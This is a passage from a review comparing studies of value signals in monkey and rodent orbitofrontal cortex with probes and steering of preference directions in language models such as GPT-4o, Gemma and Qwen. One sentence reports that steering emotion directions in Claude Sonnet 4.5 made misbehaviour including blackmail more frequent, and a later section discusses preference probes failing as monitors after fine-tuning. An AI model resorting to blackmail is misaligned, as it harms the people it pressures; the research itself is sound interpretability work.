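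In 42 sessions with two monkeys, stimulation during the second offer made the curve less steep without noticeably changing the relative value. In 49 sessions with stimulation during the first offer, the curve stayed as steep as before. The monkeys responded as quickly as usual, made no more errors and were no more likely to repeat their last choice. Ballesta and colleagues reason that the monkeys had to value each offer as it appeared but could compare the two only after seeing both, so they conclude that the current disrupted the comparison. This fits the recordings in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019), in which many OFC neurons encoded the difference in value when the second of two options appeared.

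The conclusion was reached by elimination and assumes that noise in the value of the first offer would have disrupted the choice as much as noise in the value of the second. The effect of current is also odd, because choices became noisier at 5 to 15 microamps and at 125, but not at 25 or 50. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons and so disrupt the balance of the circuit. They do not claim that the comparison happens only in the OFC. The shift towards the juice with the wider range is better evidence that value signals affect choice, because the theory predicted its direction.

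### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents

If the OFC normally supplies values to the choice, silencing it should make choices worse. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues silenced the OFC by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons while mice smelled two offers and chose between them. In all seven mice, choices became noisier, and the relative value of the juices rose in some sessions and fell in others. In two of the mice, inhibitory neurons throughout the brain could respond to light, so the light might have silenced neighbouring areas too. But the other five had light-sensitive neurons only in the OFC, and their results were the same. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein chose as usual, so the light itself was not distracting them.

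According to Ballesta and colleagues, the silenced mice followed simple rules instead, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side. The mice therefore needed the OFC to choose by value. The experiment does not show whether the OFC assigns the values, compares them or does both.

Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, trained rats to choose between blackcurrant and lemon water. Patterns on a screen showed the flavour and amount of each offer, and trained rats picked the larger amount 82 per cent of the time. The researchers silenced one of four areas while the rats looked at the patterns:

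| Area silenced | Rats | Choice of the larger amount | Flavour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFC | 12 | Impaired | Disrupted |
| Dorsomedial striatum | 6 | Impaired | Unchanged |
| Prelimbic cortex | 7 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | 6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The prelimbic result illustrates that decoding a value signal from an area does not establish that the brain uses it. Ottenheimer and colleagues tracked a stable code for cue value across days in this area, though in mice that made no choices. Gore and colleagues' rats could choose without it, at least when the other areas were working.

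The researchers also found that silencing only the OFC's connection to the dorsomedial striatum impaired the choice of larger amounts but left flavour preferences intact. Silencing the OFC's connection to the thalamus had no effect. Flavour preferences therefore probably influence choice by some other route from the OFC.

The OFC may send the striatum something closer to a choice than a value. In both areas, neurons mostly tracked the amount offered on each side and the side the rat chose. On trials where the rat took the larger amount, the choice signal in the OFC led the one in the striatum by about 24 milliseconds. On other trials, the striatum's signal led by about 45 milliseconds. Each average is uncertain by roughly 25 milliseconds, so the difference between the two kinds of trial is more reliable than either lead.

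In a control task, the rats saw a single cue and had no choice to make. They responded faster to cues for larger rewards, even with the OFC silenced. They must have remembered what the cues were worth without the OFC, which complicates the idea that it supplies the values. They seem to have needed it to turn those values into a choice.

### A null result in the same kind of task

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) got a very different result from six rats. The rats chose between pairs of food pellets in flavours such as banana and bacon. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets. On half of the trials in a test session, light silenced the medial OFC from the start of the trial until the rat touched a screen.

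If the rats had lost their flavour values, they should have chosen by number alone, and the ratio at which they were indifferent between the flavours should have moved towards 1:1. Across 50 sessions, that ratio averaged about 1.65:1 whether the light was on or off. The 95 per cent confidence interval with the light on was 1.56 to 1.74, so the experiment would have detected a shift of about a tenth. Choices were also no noisier with the light on.

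This null result is more informative than most because Gardner and colleagues showed that their inactivation worked. It disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a progressive ratio task, where each reward requires more effort than the last. In an earlier experiment, they had also found that silencing the lateral OFC had no effect on choice, even though the inactivation was strong enough to disrupt rats' responses to devalued food. They conclude that several overlapping circuits probably support this kind of choice.

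Gradual compensation of the kind seen in LIP doesn't fit these data well, because choices were normal in the first third of the experiment and in roughly the first 30 per cent of each session. Compensation could still have happened within each trial. Gardner and colleagues also silenced the medial and lateral parts in separate experiments, so either part could have compensated for the other.

### Values for learning

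An animal can also use a value to learn without using it to choose. In Q-learning, an action's value guides the next choice and is also used to compute the prediction error. Most tasks mix these uses because the animal learns about the same options it chooses between. Miller and colleagues separated them with a two-step task.

A rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. One of them opened the left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and the right one otherwise, and the other choice port did the reverse. The rat had to enter whichever outcome port opened, where it received water with a probability of either 80 or 20 per cent. These odds swapped at unpredictable times. The rat therefore learned about the outcome ports but chose between the choice ports, whose values it had to work out:

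Q(c) = P(left | c) V(left) + P(right | c) V(right)

Here V is the learned value of an outcome port and c is a choice port. If the left outcome port is worth 0.7 and the right one 0.3, the choice ports are worth 0.62 and 0.38. The rats' choices fitted a model that plans this way and also tends to repeat past choices.

Miller and colleagues recorded 477 units in the OFC of six rats. When the rat entered an outcome port, 36 per cent of the units encoded that port's value. At most 7 per cent encoded the difference in value between the choice ports, and 13 per cent the value of the chosen port. Researchers looking only for "value" would have found it easily, but most of the signals they found would have concerned the items the rats were learning about.

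In nine other rats, the researchers silenced the OFC either while the animal was at the outcome port or from then until its next choice. Silencing at the outcome reduced the planning-like influence of past rewards on the next choice. Silencing during the choice period had no detectable effect. The effects in the two periods differed significantly, which is stronger evidence than finding an effect in one and none in the other.

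To work out what the silencing had disrupted, Miller and colleagues damaged their model in different ways and compared its behaviour with the rats'. After each visit, the model mixes a port's old value with the new reward, using weights of, say, 0.6 and 0.4. A reward of 1 then raises one port's value from 0.7 to 0.82 and another's from 0.3 to 0.58, leaving a gap of 0.24 due to earlier rewards. If half of the old value's weight is moved to a neutral value of 0.5, the results become 0.76 and 0.64, and the gap shrinks to 0.12. A port's new value is still 0.4 higher after a reward of 1 than after no reward, as it was before the change.

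The rats behaved like this damaged model. Silencing the OFC reduced the influence of the previous two outcomes but had no detectable effect on the influence of the latest one. Blocking the signal for the new reward should have reduced the influence of the latest outcome, and blocking the values of the choice ports should have reduced the influence of all past outcomes. Miller and colleagues conclude that the rat OFC supplies the expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

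Such a signal still affects choices, but only later ones, through what the animal learns. It also may not represent value in general. Every reward was a water drop of the same size, so the neurons could have been encoding the expectation of water specifically, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge.

### A signal that drives choice but is not value

Interventions can show that the brain uses a signal, but not what the signal represents. One example comes from Lebedeva and colleagues, whose wheel-turning mice often repeated past choices. The researchers modelled the log odds of turning right as P + R, plus a constant for any bias towards one side. P is a running average of the mouse's past choices, and R is a running average of which side the rewards had favoured. P had more than three times as much influence as R.

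Just before the cue to move, while the mice held the wheel still, only activity in the anterior secondary motor cortex predicted the coming choice. This activity followed P and had no detectable relationship to R. The researchers used session permutation, so slow drift is an unlikely explanation.

They then silenced the area during the choice on a random fifth of trials in six mice. The mice became less likely to repeat their previous choice, and their typical response time rose from 1.9 to 2.6 seconds. They also chose the better side less often, and past rewards had less influence on their choices. The area therefore seems to help carry out choices in general, including repeated ones.

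This signal mostly reflected what the mice had done before, but a researcher could easily have mistaken it for a value signal. Because the mice mostly chose the better side, a decoder fitted to action values would probably have worked to some extent. Silencing the area would also have changed the mice's choices. Both results would have seemed to confirm that values encoded in the area drove behaviour.

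The same experiments show that an intervention can easily miss a role in learning. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex during the choice had no significant effect, and silencing it after the outcome on scattered trials barely changed later choices. But when the researchers silenced it after every outcome for half a session, the mice took longer to notice that the better side had switched. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding in the rat OFC, although the brain area and task were different.

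### Why the experiments disagree

As of 2022, disturbing the OFC had affected choices in monkeys and mice, but in rats it had left choices intact or affected only learning. A difference between species could have explained the conflict. Gore and colleagues' 2023 experiment makes that unlikely, because disturbing the OFC affected choices in rats too.

The kind of choice may matter more. Some researchers have proposed that animals need the OFC only when they choose between different goods, such as two juices. That would explain Miller and colleagues' result, because their rats worked only for water, but not Gardner and colleagues' result, because their rats chose among six flavours of food.

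Miller and colleagues suggest that the OFC may help to revise an animal's plans whenever new information arrives. This revision looks like learning in their task, where the information comes with the outcome of a trial, and like deliberation when an animal sees two new offers just before it chooses. This could reconcile their findings with those from mice and monkeys, and with the control task in which Gore and colleagues' rats responded normally to single cues.

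Practice could explain the null results if rats that have seen the same offers many times no longer need to work out what to choose. Silencing the OFC should then matter most when a rat is first offered a pair of goods. But Gore and colleagues' rats, like the mice, had also learned their task well before any silencing, so practice can't be the whole explanation.

The methods also differ. Gardner and colleagues used a protein that inhibits neurons directly, whereas the mouse experiments activated inhibitory neurons, which often silences an area more completely. Gore and colleagues used another inhibitory protein and targeted the ventrolateral OFC. If a few working neurons are enough for a familiar choice, incomplete silencing could leave it intact. This explanation is speculative, since Gardner and colleagues' inactivation was strong enough to change other behaviour.

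The results from the two groups of rats therefore still conflict. Both groups chose between familiar flavours in varying amounts, and both had part of the OFC silenced while they looked at the offers, yet only one group chose worse. To resolve the conflict, a laboratory would have to run both tasks in the same rats, silence neurons by the same method, and record how many still fire.

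## What have probes of preference found in language models?

Researchers can record every unit in a language model and change any activation they choose, so they avoid most of the practical problems that left the rat experiments with conflicting results. Their hardest problem is that the utilities used to fit a probe come from the model's own answers, which may depend on how the question is asked. If the answers do, the probe will learn that dependence along with the preference.

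### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models, all released by the end of 2024, forced choices between outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They called their project "utility engineering", which covers measuring a model's utilities and changing them.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. They chose more decisively and more often made the same choice when given the same comparison in a different form. Mazeika and colleagues also checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, which occurred less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models.

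They then compared the utility of a gamble, such as equal chances of $100 and nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller in larger models, so these models came closer to the standard rule that the two should be equal. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

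Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have acquired value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their results show that one ranking summarises most of a large model's answers. But a model that had only learned which outcomes people generally consider better would also answer consistently, and probably more so as it grew. Larger models' utilities also resembled one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. That data could have given the models similar preferences, or similar knowledge of what people prefer.

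Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside the models by fitting linear probes to the activations produced by each outcome's description. They calculated each outcome's μ and σ² from these activations, using the weights that best predicted the model's choices, instead of fitting the two values separately for each outcome. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as the separately fitted ones. Mazeika and colleagues took this as direct evidence that the models represent utility. They likened it to findings in other species, citing a 2014 study of dopamine neurons by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz.

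Larger models also represent the content of a sentence in more detail, which weakens the inference because that detail would help a probe predict any ranking that depends on content. Mazeika and colleagues left interventions on these representations to future work, so their results don't show that the models use the information the probes decode.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

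The best-known result of utility engineering concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between saving different numbers of people in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

One life in Japan has the same utility as N lives in the United States when N = exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a_US). For GPT-4o, N was roughly ten.

The exchange rate depends heavily on how much the model responds to numbers, because the gap between the countries appears in an exponent. If a were half as large and the gap stayed the same, the rate would be a hundred to one. A slight preference for one country can therefore appear extreme in a model that responds weakly to the number of lives.

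In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o had such a lean at all by asking it to compare the same countries on two rating scales. On the four-point scale, every answer favoured one country or the other, and the model again ranked some countries above others. The five-point scale added a middle option, "no preference", which GPT-4o chose in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not repeat the original analysis exactly, but they used the same method for both scales.

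They conclude that the apparent preferences result largely from how researchers ask. GPT-4o may instead have a slight lean and have learned in training to deny such leanings whenever a neutral answer is available. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny favouring any country if asked directly. The results from the two rating scales fit both explanations.

Mazeika and colleagues checked for some effects of format. When a model had no clear preference, it often picked the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit better. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or changed the option labels. But all these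 versions forced a choice between two outcomes, so utilities that are stable across them may still disappear when the model can decline to choose.

Khan and colleagues found format effects in GPT-4o and four other models. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, models rated cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

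*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) likewise reports that the preferences researchers obtain depend on the question and the model. It adds that people are inconsistent too, so the useful question is whether models are more inconsistent than the people they stand in for.

Random inconsistency in the labels limits how accurate a probe can appear. If noise makes up 36 per cent of the variance in the test utilities, a probe that measured the underlying preference perfectly would correlate with those utilities at √0.64, or 0.8. With enough training data, though, random noise in the training labels largely averages out and has little effect on the probe's direction.

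Systematic effects of the format are harder to detect. Suppose half the variance in the utilities comes from a lasting preference and half from something specific to forced choices, such as a habit of favouring familiar names. If another format has an equally large but unrelated effect, a probe that predicts the forced-choice utilities perfectly will correlate with that format's utilities at only 0.5. Testing the probe on held-out outcomes doesn't reveal the problem, because their labels also come from forced choices.

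### A probe fitted to choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues tested their probe more thoroughly, in two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. The models chose among 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another.

The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream, which they call the "preference vector". To check that the probe wasn't just detecting favourite subjects, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every topic. They also gave it true and false statements, which it had not been trained on.

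| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation on unseen topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Separation of true from false statements | 1.9 | 1.27 |

The last row gives the difference between the average scores for true and false statements, divided by the typical spread within each group.

A probe could still predict preferences on new topics from descriptive features, such as the length or difficulty of a task. Gilg and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. This probe predicted the same utilities less accurately than the probes of either model, and the gap was larger on unseen topics. This suggests that the models' activations contain something beyond a description of the task. But the encoder has 8 billion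 parameters, far fewer than either model, so it may describe the tasks less well.

The probe's direction also depends on the mix of tasks. When Gilg and colleagues removed the simple instructions and refitted everything, the new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.931, but the new direction was about 45° from the original. Removing any of the other four sources changed the direction less. These refits don't change the form of the question, so they don't address Khan and colleagues' concern.

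### Changing the persona and keeping the task

To separate evaluation from description, Gilg and colleagues kept the task the same and used prompts to give the model different personas, or characters, that should evaluate the task differently. The "evil" persona enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. Without a persona prompt, the model acts as its default character, the Assistant.

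The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied a reply that carried out each request. They recorded the probe's score at the end of each reply, then subtracted the average harmless score from the average harmful one. Because the probe's zero point is arbitrary, the sign of a single score isn't meaningful, but the subtraction cancels the zero point, so the sign of the difference can be interpreted.

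| Probe fitted to | Harmful minus harmless, as the Assistant | Harmful minus harmless, as the evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| The text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model acted as the Assistant, and the reverse when it acted as the evil persona. The encoder also received the persona prompt, but the gap between its scores shrank by about two-thirds without reversing. Its scores for true and false statements did reverse when a prompt told the model to lie. The evil-persona result is therefore evidence that Gemma's activations track the persona's preferences more closely than the encoder does, but the encoder isn't a purely descriptive baseline.

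The reversal is also less general than the headline figures suggest. It appeared clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied reply. In Qwen at the end of the reply, and in both models at the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed towards zero but did not cross it.

In both models, smaller changes to the prompt shifted the probe's scores and the model's choices together. After "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese", changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. A representation of what is praised in the prompt could produce this result without tracking what the model favours. Gilg and colleagues therefore gave the model conflicting preferences, such as a love of mathematics and a dislike of cheese, without specifying which should take priority, and offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The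 changes in scores and choices still correlated at 0.88, which is hard to explain as simple obedience to the prompt.

In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. They then ranked 50 tasks by how much the change affected their scores. The task about that subject ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons with Gemma and 26 of 28 with Qwen.

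### One probe, several personas

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on the Assistant could predict the preferences of six other personas in Gemma. If the probe measured only what the Assistant would like, its predictions should match another persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. The Assistant's utilities correlated with the evil persona's at −0.146, but the probe's predictions from the evil persona's activations correlated with that persona's utilities at +0.243. The difference suggests that the two personas share part of a representation, although the predictions account for only about 6 per cent of the variance in the evil persona's utilities.

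The probe did better than this baseline for every pair of personas, whichever one it was trained on. But it remained biased towards its training persona. Across 30 pairs that left out the Assistant, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. Someone using such a probe to monitor a model would therefore learn more about the training persona's preferences than about those of the persona being played.

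### Steering a choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction the probe reads by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. They showed Gemma two tasks, added the preference vector to the activations for one task's words, and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. The length of each change was at most 6 per cent of the residual stream's average length.

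Gemma chose the steered task about 1 per cent of the time at one end of this range and about 99 per cent at the other. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect, so the result doesn't come from general disruption. Steering only one of the tasks produced about half as large a swing. When both tasks were harmless, making one less attractive worked much better than making it more attractive. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already valued most of these tasks highly.

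The same direction steered the choices of all six other personas, moving them on average from about 5 to 95 per cent. Adding it to the words of a harmless task made the evil persona choose that task, which is evidence that the direction does more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open conversation, the effect depended on the persona. Steering made the evil persona's replies more evil, but the Assistant's replies stayed at the bottom of the same scale.

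Selection accounts for part of the effect's size. Gilg and colleagues chose the layer for steering with 50 pairs of tasks, then measured the effect on another 150. Two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. They also extended the range from 5 to 6 per cent after looking at the results for the 150 pairs, so the figures of 1 and 99 per cent are exploratory. Selection alone cannot explain so large an effect, but an independent test with the layer and range fixed in advance might give somewhat less extreme figures.

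Steering with the preference vector can change Gemma's choices, but the vector is not necessary for them. When the researchers deleted its direction from the activations for every word, at the layer where steering had worked best, Gemma still made the same choice in about 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Deleting random directions changed more choices, leaving about 75 to 96 per cent the same. The direction's small share of the residual stream, one direction out of 5,376, does not explain why deleting it had less effect, since the random directions were just as small. Gilg and colleagues think it more likely that the model spreads the choice over many directions and can choose without this one.

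Activations at the place where the probe reads can carry a choice as well as a value. In a further experiment, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the activations at the marker that ends the user's message from one run into the other. In a sample of 200 prompts, this switched the model's choice about 84 per cent of the time. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the copying still switched the choice about 31 per cent of the time. Since neither original task was present, the copied activations could only have carried information about which position to choose, the first or the second. The probe was trained on prompts with a single task, so it can't have learned this positional signal, though a probe trained on pairs could easily have done so.

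### Where the preference vector fails

The probe predicted preferences better on Qwen, the larger model, than on Gemma, but it barely steered Qwen's choices. Its correlation with utilities was 0.946 at Qwen's most accurate layer, compared with 0.874 at Gemma's steering layer. Steering changed Qwen's choices by at most 0.06 across six layers, compared with 0.94 for Gemma on the same scale. Making the added vector up to 40 times longer did not steadily increase the effect on Qwen.

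The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, so it could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts to process each token, and that steering a single direction tends to work less well in such models. Model size could also matter, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of architecture because it tested only one model of each kind.

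An accurate probe can also steer poorly in a smaller model without this design. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the conflicts raised the study's measure of steering from 0.132 to only 0.156, while the average of four other probes raised it to 0.530.

The probe also failed when training had changed the model's character. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen further (fine-tuned it) on examples of a sadistic persona, then applied the Assistant's probe to the new model. The probe's scores correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the scores of a probe trained on the sadist correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.05. When each probe was tested on the persona it was trained on, the correlation was 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

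This failure matters because a preference probe would be most useful when training has changed a model's preferences without anyone noticing. But the failure isn't universal. Gilg and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that another group had fine-tuned to have particular characters, and the original model's probe beat the baseline for all eleven. For a character trained to give subtly malicious advice, the probe reached a correlation of 0.25, even though the original and fine-tuned models' utilities correlated at −0.14. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the preferences of different personas may share a space in smaller models but be represented separately in larger ones.

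Other directions besides the preference vector also predict preferences. The researchers removed the vector from Gemma's activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. Each new direction was at right angles to the earlier ones, yet accuracy on new tasks from familiar topics barely fell. Accuracy on unseen topics fell sharply after the first removal, which is good evidence that the original direction generalises best. But the second direction tracked the preferences of different personas almost as well as the first, with a typical correlation of 0.55, against 0.58 for the first. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is the one the model uses. No independent group appears to have repeated their experiments yet.

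### What is good and what is true

The preference vector separated true from false statements without being trained to do so. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) offer a possible explanation in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, where they argue that a model uses one direction for both approval and belief.

One study asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose 175 statements, such as that abortion should be legal. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and, unlike a probe, doesn't use the model's answers as labels. At layer 28 of 48, the main direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's final answers.

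Steering along this direction also shifted the model's ratings of whether news headlines were positive or negative. It changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". When the researchers steered against the right answer in a task about alphabetical order, the model sometimes invented reasons for the wrong answer, such as claiming that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h".

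To compare approval with belief, Lu and colleagues had the model judge simple facts about the order of letters and extracted a separate "truth" direction. The statements' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.995. This does not prove that the directions are nearly the same, because a high correlation is easy to get when statements fall into two groups. For example, if true statements average 1 and false ones −1 on both directions, with a spread of 0.1 within each group, the correlation will be about 0.99 even if the variation within the groups is unrelated between the two directions. The steering results are better evidence that the model uses a common direction.

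It remains unclear what that direction represents. Supporting a policy, calling a statement true and choosing the word "correct" are all forms of agreement. Lu and colleagues accept that the direction mixes valence (how good or bad something is) with assent (agreement), and call it the "valence-assent axis". This mixture is a problem for finding preferences, because a model can agree that a disaster happened without favouring it. A test could separate the two by using true and false statements about both welcome and unwelcome events. If a probe scores a true report of a famine higher than a false report of a good harvest, it is responding more to truth than to value.

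The same test would be useful for Gilg and colleagues' probe. Their steering result is harder to explain as agreement, because Gemma was choosing between tasks, and a request to write a poem is neither true nor false. The vector could still represent general approval of both tasks and statements.

### Directions for emotions

A third approach starts from emotions instead of choices or judgements. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), Sofroniew and colleagues identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 earlier the same year. Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and made some kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail, more frequent. The main dimension of variation among the emotions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

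Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the analysis of these directions in two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had models write nine stories about each emotion without naming it, averaged the activations over each set of stories, and subtracted patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral texts. The main dimension again correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness, at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

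These are the best results from any layer, and results varied widely between layers. In Apertus the correlation was near zero in the first half of the network, then rose sharply. In Gemma it peaked early and then collapsed when the researchers used stories generated by Apertus. The direction that matched pleasantness also changed from layer to layer, so a probe fitted at one layer may not work at another.

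A second dimension in Claude had correlated with arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is) at 0.66. In the smaller models, this correlation depended on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 with stories by Gemma, but no more than 0.21 with stories by Apertus.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, studied a model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Using 205,200 stories written by Claude, Hollowell found a pleasantness dimension in the model that correlated with people's ratings at 0.72. The arousal result held only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

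This replication counts against reading the pleasantness dimension as a measure of what a model favours. To predict stories, a model has to represent joy as pleasant and grief as unpleasant, because that affects what characters do next. It can do this without having an assistant's preferences. Hollowell also found that at least 52 per cent of the emotion directions were most active on tokens with no emotional meaning of their own. Even in texts that contained the emotion's name, activation peaked on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time.

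Neither replication tested whether these directions influence a model's preferences, which is the more important claim. Van der Ben and colleagues list steering as future work, and Hollowell reproduced only the representations. The evidence that emotion directions affect choices therefore comes from Claude alone.

The preference vector, the valence-assent axis and the pleasantness dimension could be one direction found in three ways, or three directions that overlap because people tend to like, endorse and enjoy the same things. The studies used different models, so their results don't show which. To find out, a researcher would have to extract all three from the same layer of one model, measure the angles between them, and steer the same choices with each. If the part of the preference vector at right angles to the other two could still steer choices between tasks, the model would be using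 something more specific than agreement or pleasantness.

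## When does a readable signal in a model fail to explain its choices?

A probe can predict a model's preferences accurately and still hardly change its choices when used for steering, as Gilg and colleagues' probe did in Qwen. Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a similar gap in *Representation Without Control*, a study of gambling. They could tell from a model's activations whether a past loss was settled, but steering along the same direction had little effect on how much the model bet.

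### Paper losses and realised losses

People take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is final, which economists call the realization effect. A gambler who is 100 francs down but still at the table has a paper loss, and tends to bet more in the hope of winning it back. Once the gambler has paid up, the loss is realised, and the next bet tends to be smaller.

Walsh and Barkett first asked 25 language models to name a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and to rate their appetite for risk from 1 to 5. The answers depended on how the prompt described an earlier outcome, but not in the way people's choices do. For example, larger realised losses raised the models' wagers.

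They then turned to Gemma 3 4B and wrote pairs of prompts that described the same outcome as either paper or realised. From 756 of these pairs they computed the average activation for each version at layer 18 and subtracted one from the other:

v = mean(realised) − mean(paper)

A prompt's score is its projection onto v. The realised version usually scored higher, including in prompts that played no part in computing v.

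| Prompts | Pairs | Realised version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the direction | 756 | 89.2% |
| Held out, same kind | 756 | 91.1% |
| Asking for a wager or investment | 324 | 80.6% |
| Written by another model, same kind | 28 | 92.9% |
| Written by another model, asking for a wager or investment | 12 | 75.0% |

A prompt that scored one standard deviation higher drew a wager 84 francs larger, but this difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant when Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject, the amount, whether it was a gain or a loss, the source of the prompt and its role in the pair. Without such controls, the score and the wager can correlate even if neither affects the other. This would happen if, for example, casino prompts had both higher scores and higher wagers than finance prompts.

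The last of these controls may be too strict, because a prompt's role in its pair is presumably whether it is the paper or the realised version, and v was built to capture that difference. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing the two prompts in each pair. Pairs with a larger gap in score did not have a noticeably larger gap in wager (the correlation was 0.07) or in risk rating (0.001). But this analysis would miss an effect of constant size. If realising a loss cut every wager by 40 francs, the gap in wagers would be unrelated to the gap in scores.

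In a more direct test, Walsh and Barkett steered the model by adding v, scaled to a standard length, to the activations at the last token of 648 prompts. Pushes towards "realised" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but a push towards "paper" also raised it by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength, for both wagers and risk ratings.

### How much the null result shows

A median change of zero does not rule out an effect, because the median would still be zero if 40 per cent of the answers on a five-point scale moved one point in the same direction. The average risk ratings hint at an effect. They changed by +0.09 with the push towards "paper", then by +0.01, −0.03, −0.05 and −0.08 as the push towards "realised" grew stronger. The human effect would predict this order, but the differences are tiny and could be noise, and Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals.

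The pushes may also have been too small. On prompts that asked for a wager or investment, the two versions differed by 137 points on average. If steering strength is on the same scale, the only push towards "paper", at −50, covered about a third of that gap. Steering changed only the last token, so later layers could still pick up the original status from earlier tokens.

A positive control, a test in which the intervention should work, can show whether an edit is strong enough to have an effect. In Gardner and colleagues' control, silencing the same neurons with the same light changed rats' behaviour in another task. For their control, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each scenario as paper or realised. Steering in one direction raised the share of "realised" answers from 14 per cent to 20 per cent, and steering in the other lowered it to 12 per cent. Both shifts were in the expected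 direction, but Gemma was close to chance even without steering, and labelled only 17 per cent of the realised scenarios correctly across the three runs. The control also used a slightly different v, computed from all the pairs, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. This control is therefore too weak to show that the steering method works.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers planned a check in advance. Steering at the point where a model gives its answer should have changed that answer, but it changed none of 400 answers. The researchers therefore called their steering result uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the signal.

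With steering at −50, about a third of Gemma's replies did not contain exactly two whole numbers, and the rate was close to half for prompts written by one of the three source models. Walsh and Barkett repeated their analysis without these malformed replies and again found small average shifts and medians of zero. But dropping them would hide the effect if steering disrupted the format most in the prompts where it would also have changed the wager most.

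Walsh and Barkett think v probably tracks the meaning of the prompt without affecting the choice of a number. They limit the null result to one model, one layer and one way of steering. Their evidence rules out a strong effect of this edit on Gemma's wagers, but it doesn't show that the wagers are unaffected by whether a loss is settled.

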